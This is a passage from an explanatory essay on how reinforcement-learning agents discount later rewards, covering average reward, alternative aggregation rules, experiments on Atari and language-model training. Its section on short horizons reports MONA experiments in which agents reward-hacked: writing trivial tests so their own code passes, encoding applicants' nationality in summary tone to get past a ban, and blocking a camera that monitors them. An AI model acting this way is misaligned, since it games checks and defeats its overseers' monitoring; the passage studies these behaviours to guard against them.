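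Tying the factor to events can also solve the problem of the time step. If discounting happens only at handovers, an engineer can change how often the robot acts without changing how it weighs one shift against the next. But the agent may control the event. A robot that earns a positive reward at every step and has a factor of 0 at the handover will put off the handover as long as it can. If it receives a negative reward at every step instead, it will hurry to the handover with its work unfinished. White's analysis, unlike Pitis's, requires every factor to be at most 1.

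A designer who doesn't want to discount can use average reward, the long-run reward per step. In the engine example, this is 0.5 with timely replacement and 0.2 without. Bowling and colleagues compare policies by their expected running totals, much as the overtaking criterion compares streams. They show that when every discount factor is one, a policy with a higher average eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. When two averages are equal, the running total can break the tie. An agent that starts with a fresh engine and one that starts with a worn engine both average 0.5 if they replace worn engines, but the first stays ahead by 1 in expected total.

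Average reward suits a machine that runs indefinitely and can recover from its errors, but not a task in which temporary losses matter, because such losses don't change the long-run average.

### Replacing the sum

Some goals don't concern a total of any kind. A chemist searching for a drug may care only about the best compound found, and the designer of a self-driving car may care most about its worst moment. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the rewards as they are and change the rule that combines them. For the discounted maximum, the rule is

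value = max(present reward, γ × value of what follows).

If a sequence is valued by its largest discounted reward, then with γ = 0.9 the rewards 5, 1 and 8 have a value of 6.48, because the 8 is two steps away and 0.9² × 8 = 6.48. This rule is an aggregator in Koopmans's sense, so an algorithm can still work backwards one step at a time. Other rules require more than one running number, such as the maximum and minimum for the range of a sequence, or a sum and a count for the mean. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average returns with their variability, can also be computed from several running numbers.

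Not all of these rules let an agent keep its plans. Suppose an agent maximizes its mean reward. It first gets 0, then chooses between a single reward of 4 and three rewards of 3. Over the whole sequence, the means are 2 and 2.25, so it plans to take the three rewards. After it receives the 0, the means of the remaining rewards are 4 and 3, so it takes the single reward instead. To stick to its plan, it has to remember how many rewards it has received and their total.

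### Experiments with general discounting and risk

*Decoupling Time and Risk* keeps the discounted sum of rewards but allows any non-increasing sequence of weights fixed at the start. It also lets the designer choose the agent's attitude to risk. To plan consistently, the agent tracks the date and a rescaled total of the rewards it has received.

In one experiment, a simulated investor starts with 100 and can buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another, twice as valuable, for 150 at the end. Over 30 periods, a risk-neutral investor with γ = 0.99 bought the early goal in 28 per cent of runs and the late one in 70 per cent. With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + 0.05t), the figures were 44 and 59 per cent. Risk aversion had a larger effect than discounting. When the investor maximised only the average of its worst tenth of outcomes, it bought the early goal in 84 per cent of runs with hyperbolic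 weights and in 89 per cent with no discounting.

The largest experiment used 50 Atari games and the same hyperbolic weights, without risk aversion. The agent learned ten sets of values, each with its own constant discount factor, and combined them. An older method by Fedus and colleagues (2019) keeps the importance of each set fixed from step to step. The new method multiplies the importance of each set by its discount factor after every step. A couple with different discount factors can keep its plans by updating each partner's weight in the same way. After 10 million training steps, with three runs per game, the new method had the higher average return in 39 of the 50 games. The median improvement was 18 per cent and the mean was 40 per cent.

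Part of that advantage came from receiving the date. When the older method received it too, the new one still did better in 33 games, with a median improvement of 8 per cent. The new method beat an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 in 40 games, by a median of 51 per cent. That comparison is weaker evidence about discounting, because the ordinary agent didn't receive the date and learned only one set of values. An agent that learned all ten sets but acted only on the set with the highest discount factor did better than the ordinary agent in 30 games.

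These results are about how well the agents learned to play. They support keeping a general discount function consistent, but they don't give designers a reason to want hyperbolic weights.

### Discount factors in training language models

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Trainers often give it a single reward at the end, for example if the answer is correct. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. A correct answer then earns the same reward whatever its length, and the total reward stays finite because every answer ends. With γ = 0.999 per token, a reward of 1 would shrink to 0.61 for a correct answer of 500 tokens and to 0.14 for one of 2,000.

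A factor below one therefore works as a penalty on length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on school-level mathematics problems. Discounting shortened one model's answers by 22 per cent and another's by 13 per cent, with no significant change in accuracy. The researchers tried several factors and reported the one that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. So a good factor exists for these problems, but a designer would have to search for it.

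Other experiments discount by turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the response to it. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller factors led it towards binary search, which halves the range each time and needs about 5.6 turns. *IterResearch* (2025) used γ = 0.995 to train agents for long research tasks and found that they took 5.7 per cent fewer steps. If a turn contains 500 tokens, 0.995 per turn equals about 0.99999 per token, so a reported factor is hard to interpret without its unit.

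The penalty does more harm when a task needs many steps. *ProCredit* (2026) proves that one extra turn reduces the credit for every earlier turn by 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come, or 5 per cent at γ = 0.95. In its experiments, discounting made agents use fewer turns at every level of difficulty, but reduced accuracy mostly on medium and hard tasks. This may be because, at γ = 0.95, a plan that always succeeds on its fiftieth turn is worth 0.08, about the same as a five-turn attempt that succeeds one time in ten.

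If the designer is concerned about the cost of computing, keeping γ at 1 and subtracting a penalty for each turn is clearer. With a penalty of 0.005 per turn, the fifty-turn plan is worth 0.75 and the five-turn attempt 0.075. The penalty also applies to failed attempts, so an agent with no chance of success has a reason to stop early. Under discounting it has no such reason, because a failed attempt earns zero however long it lasts.

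### Short horizons as a safety measure

Designers may also shorten an agent's horizon on purpose. An agent that plans far ahead can find ways to earn reward that its designer would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Some of these schemes take several steps, and a person checking each step may miss them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the agent to maximise only the reward for its present action, which is equivalent to γ = 0. To keep the agent useful over longer periods, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look likely to help later, without seeing how they turn out.

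The method is closely related to the optimizing MDP. At γ = 0, Pitis's formula sets the reward for an action to its full utility, assuming the best behaviour afterwards. If the overseer could judge that utility perfectly, the agent would lose nothing by looking only one step ahead. In practice, the agent's foresight is limited to the overseer's.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both, in three settings.

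- *Writing tests and code.* A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, which made the second step easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests.
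- *Loan decisions.* A model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, so that it described the same finances more favourably for some applicants. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as one can without using nationality.
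- *Blocks and a camera.* In a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera with one block and then scored with both. An agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single block, as intended.

The third setting also shows that a designer can choose a horizon between the extremes. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the camera trick.

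Approval must be kept separate from results. A variant of the loan task replaced the overseer's judgement with the result that a fixed copy of the model obtained from the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though it was still maximising only its immediate reward. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers.

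The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend their method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought designers could still monitor in other ways. The method becomes more useful as agents become harder to supervise, provided that people can still tell a sensible plan from a bad one.

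### Choices and their assumptions

Each way of treating later rewards commits the designer to an assumption about the goal, the task or the agent.

| Choice | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A constant γ below one, as part of the goal | A step of delay matters equally in every state, and every step lasts equally long |
| A constant γ below one, only to help learning | Policies that do well at this γ also do well by the designer's real standard |
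| γ = 1 in a task that ends | Time taken doesn't matter unless the reward includes a charge for it |
| A factor for each transition | The designer knows how much each event should reduce concern for the future, and the agent can't exploit the events |
| Average reward | The task goes on indefinitely, and temporary losses don't matter |
| A maximum, mean or other rule in place of the sum | The goal depends on that feature of the sequence, and the agent remembers enough to keep its plans |
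| General weights fixed at the start | The starting date deserves its special role, and the agent knows the time |
| A very short horizon with an overseer's approval | The overseer can recognise useful actions before seeing their results |

The second assumption is the easiest to test, because a designer can train with several discount factors and compare the resulting policies by the real standard. Suppose that standard is average reward for the engine. The best policy for γ = 0.6 earns 0.2 per period, while the best policy for γ = 0.7 earns the full 0.5. Raising γ to 0.99 would slow learning without improving the policy.
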